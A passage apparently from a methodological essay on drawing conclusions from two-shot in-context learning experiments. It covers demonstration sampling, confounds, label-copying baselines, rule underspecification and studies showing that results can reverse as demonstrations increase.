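Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, used a design of this kind with images. For each task and each number of demonstrations, including two, they drew ten label-balanced sets, used the same ten for every query and reported the spread in results between sets. They sampled only one answer for each query with each set, so this spread also includes some randomness in the model's output.

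When many queries share a set of demonstrations, the analysis has to account for that grouping. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reassigned written category definitions to different labels and studied how models followed them. Their documents shared ten such rearrangements. To estimate uncertainty, they repeatedly drew rearrangements at random, then drew documents within each one. In a two-shot test, the researcher would draw demonstration pairs first and then queries. If every pair is tested on the same queries, the researcher also needs to resample queries across the whole study.

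### From an output to a conclusion

To move from a two-shot result to a general conclusion about ICL, a researcher needs four premises:

1. The manipulation changes only the distribution of the demonstrations.
2. The manipulation causes the change in output.
3. The change in output reflects in-context generalisation.
4. The result holds for more demonstrations and other models.

In the first premise, "distribution" refers to the procedure that produces the pairs, since two sentences do not have a distribution of their own. This is another reason to sample many pairs. Rewriting the sentences also changes their difficulty, length and vocabulary. Paraphrases can control for length and vocabulary overlap, and a second unusual style, such as biblical prose, can show whether the effect is specific to Shakespearean English. Difficulty is harder to control for, so the safest claim is about the combined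 effect of all the changes that the rewriting makes.

The causal premise is the easiest to defend, since the researcher controls every word of the prompt and can put the same query after each of the eight arrangements of the demonstrations. But with two kinds of query there are 16 conditions, which allow 120 pairwise comparisons. If none of the changes had an effect, about six comparisons would still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Hosted models can also give different answers to identical prompts. Researchers can deal with the first problem by choosing the main comparison in advance, and with the second by repeating some prompts unchanged.

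The third premise faces a more basic challenge, because a model might just copy the label of the demonstration most similar to the query. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues found that adding similar labelled examples to the prompt raised scores substantially on two of their three political-text tasks. When they dropped the language model and gave each text the most common label among the same examples, they recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement.

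Swapping the labels on a fixed pair of demonstrations shows whether the model uses the pairing of texts and labels at all. If it only uses the demonstrations to recognise a familiar task, its answers should stay much the same. If its answers reverse, it may be copying labels or may have inferred a rule. Comparing its accuracy with the accuracy it would get by always copying the label of the more similar demonstration helps to distinguish these, since only accuracy above that baseline is evidence of something more than copying.

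Wang, Wu and colleagues edited pictures so that the correct answer conflicted with what a model would expect, for example by giving a peacock three legs. With 16 demonstrations, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B rose by 27 points on edited images but only 3 on ordinary ones. Learning the answer format should have helped with both, but accuracy on ordinary images was already close to its ceiling, so it had less room to improve.

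Even a clear success on a two-shot sentiment test would demonstrate only a small part of generalisation. Lampinen and colleagues distinguish what a model learns from context, how it learns it and how it applies it. In a two-shot sentiment test, the model usually has to infer the rule from examples and apply it to another review in the same format. This does not test whether the model could learn the rule from an explanation or use it in another way, such as writing a review with a given label.

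### Two examples and 256 rules

Two demonstrations are also consistent with many labelling rules. Suppose a review has three yes-or-no features: whether it praises the film, whether it addresses the reader, and whether it contains the word "film". There are 2³ = 8 combinations. A labelling rule gives each combination one of two labels, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Two demonstrations with different combinations fix two of the eight labels, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 rules.

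For any combination not in the prompt, 32 of these rules give "Positive" and 32 give "Negative". If all 256 rules were equally plausible at the start, the demonstrations would provide no information about a new kind of review. Even with seven demonstrations, the two remaining rules would give opposite labels to the eighth combination. A learner can generalise only if it considers some rules more plausible than others before it sees the examples. Picking one rule out of 256 takes eight binary choices. The two demonstrations settle two of them, so this prior has to settle the other six.

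The two modern reviews from the first example show how much depends on the prior.

| Review | Praises the film | Addresses the reader | Contains "film" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plot drags and the jokes fall flat. | No | No | No | Negative |
| You will love every minute of this film. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| The acting is superb and the ending surprised me. | Yes | No | No | ? |

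Even if the model considers only rules based on a single feature, each of the three features gives a rule that fits the demonstrations. The rule based on praise labels the query "Positive", and the other two label it "Negative". A capable model answers "Positive" because sentiment is a more plausible basis for a label than the word "film", and the label words suggest sentiment.

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested which feature GPT-3 models use when two features predict the demonstration labels equally well. The models were strongly biased toward sentiment over superficial features such as punctuation. Instructions and meaningful label words could change which feature a model used, but strong biases were hard to overcome.

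The pair "You will love every minute of this film" and "You will hate every minute of this film" differs only in sentiment, which leaves only one of the three single-feature rules possible. If a Shakespearean rewrite adds "thou" to only one review of a pair, the shifted pair becomes more ambiguous than the matched one. That ambiguity might lower accuracy by itself, as it did in Tong and colleagues' experiments on sports and people.

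### From two demonstrations to a hundred

Adding demonstrations can reverse a two-shot result. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, Lin and Lee (2024) gave GPT-4 examples of biased addition, in which the answers differed systematically from the true sums. They measured how often GPT-4's answers matched each of the true sum and the biased rule.

| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
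|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 25.0% | 63.8% | 66.1% | 50.7% | 20.7% | 14.9% |
| Biased rule | 0.0% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 39.5% | 75.6% | 83.2% |

After two demonstrations that contradicted ordinary addition, GPT-4 still mostly added normally. After eight, it mostly followed the demonstrations. Researchers who tested only two would have concluded that GPT-4 could not learn the biased rule from a prompt.

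Lin and Lee explain such reversals as a switch from task recognition (which they call task retrieval) to task learning. Their mathematical model treats pretraining tasks as clusters of similar linear rules. Demonstrations change both each cluster's probability and the position of its centre, and the probabilities can change much faster.

Suppose a familiar cluster centres on the rule y = x, but every demonstration has x = 1 and y = 3. After k demonstrations, the slope at the centre of the cluster is

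(1 + 3kδ) / (1 + kδ)

δ is the variance of the rules within a cluster divided by the variance of the noise in the labels. If δ is 0.05, the slope is 1.18 after two demonstrations and 2.67 after 100. Two demonstrations barely change the rule, though they may already change which cluster is most probable.

With only a few demonstrations, a model can therefore choose the wrong skill, which more demonstrations would correct. Lin and Lee call the resulting rise in error "early ascent" and prove that it can occur when pretraining tasks form tight clusters and the most misleading cluster would give a higher error than having no demonstrations. In one example, they showed GPT-3.5 the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, and then "What is the color of banana?" The model answered the second question in Korean instead of translating it.

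The model assumes linear rules and ideal pretraining, so it does not predict when a particular language model will change modes. In Lin and Lee's simulation of early ascent, retrieval dominated for up to 32 demonstrations.

De Wynter's broader study tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 on nine tasks with 0, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 demonstrations. The tasks included checking paths through mazes and deciding whether a string of digits contained an even number of zeros. In seven of the nine tasks, average accuracy across the models was highest with 50 or 100 demonstrations. Accuracy on the other two peaked at 5 and 10.

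In five tasks, the worst prompt had two demonstrations and no instruction. On one maze task, prompts without instructions averaged 9% accuracy with two demonstrations and 77% with 100. The task was a yes-or-no question, so guessing would have given about 50%. The two-shot score was far lower because de Wynter counted any answer in the wrong format as incorrect, and two demonstrations were often not enough to convey the format. In a two-shot test scored this way, a formatting problem could look like a failure to learn the task. Comparing the probabilities of the two labels would avoid this problem.

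In the same study, de Wynter moved the test inputs away from the distribution of the demonstrations. Accuracy fell with distance for all the main types of prompt, most steeply for those with worked reasoning. More demonstrations raised accuracy overall, but it still fell with distance. De Wynter designed the problems to make prior knowledge less useful, so the results may overstate how many demonstrations a familiar task such as sentiment classification needs. The study also excluded reasoning models.

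Other studies disagree about whether the effect of a mismatch grows or shrinks with more demonstrations. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023), a single demonstration often gave lower accuracy than none, particularly with GPT-3.5. More demonstrations usually improved accuracy both within and across domains, except in sentiment analysis, but the gap between in-domain and cross-domain accuracy either widened or stayed about the same. However, the effect of a consistent mismatch in symbols faded in Tong and colleagues' longer prompts, and the effect of reckless financial advice on Gemini also faded. In Liu, Li and colleagues' cross-domain tests, the trend depended on the model and task.

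Researchers can check a two-shot result by running a smaller test with 4, 8, 16 and 50 demonstrations. This test needs only prompts in which the demonstrations are all matched or all shifted, in several random orders. Repeating it on models of different sizes is just as important. In the image experiments, 16 demonstrations raised Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy at judging the direction of objects in unusual poses by 40 points but lowered the 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy by 12.

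The table assumes a two-shot study with both orders, many pairs and a zero-shot baseline.

| Claim | What a two-shot result can do |
|---|---|
| Replacing modern demonstrations with Shakespearean ones changed this model's accuracy on these queries | Support it |
| A shifted demonstration had more effect in the second position than in the first | Support it |
| The shifted demonstrations changed the model's sensitivity to negation | Support it, if the study includes both kinds of query |
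| Style caused the change, not length or shared words | Suggest it, more strongly with paraphrase controls |
| The shifted demonstrations made the model favour another familiar task | Suggest it |
| The model learned a new rule from the two demonstrations | Not support it without further tests |
| The effect will be similar with 8 or 50 demonstrations | Not support it |
| Other models will respond in the same way | Not support it |
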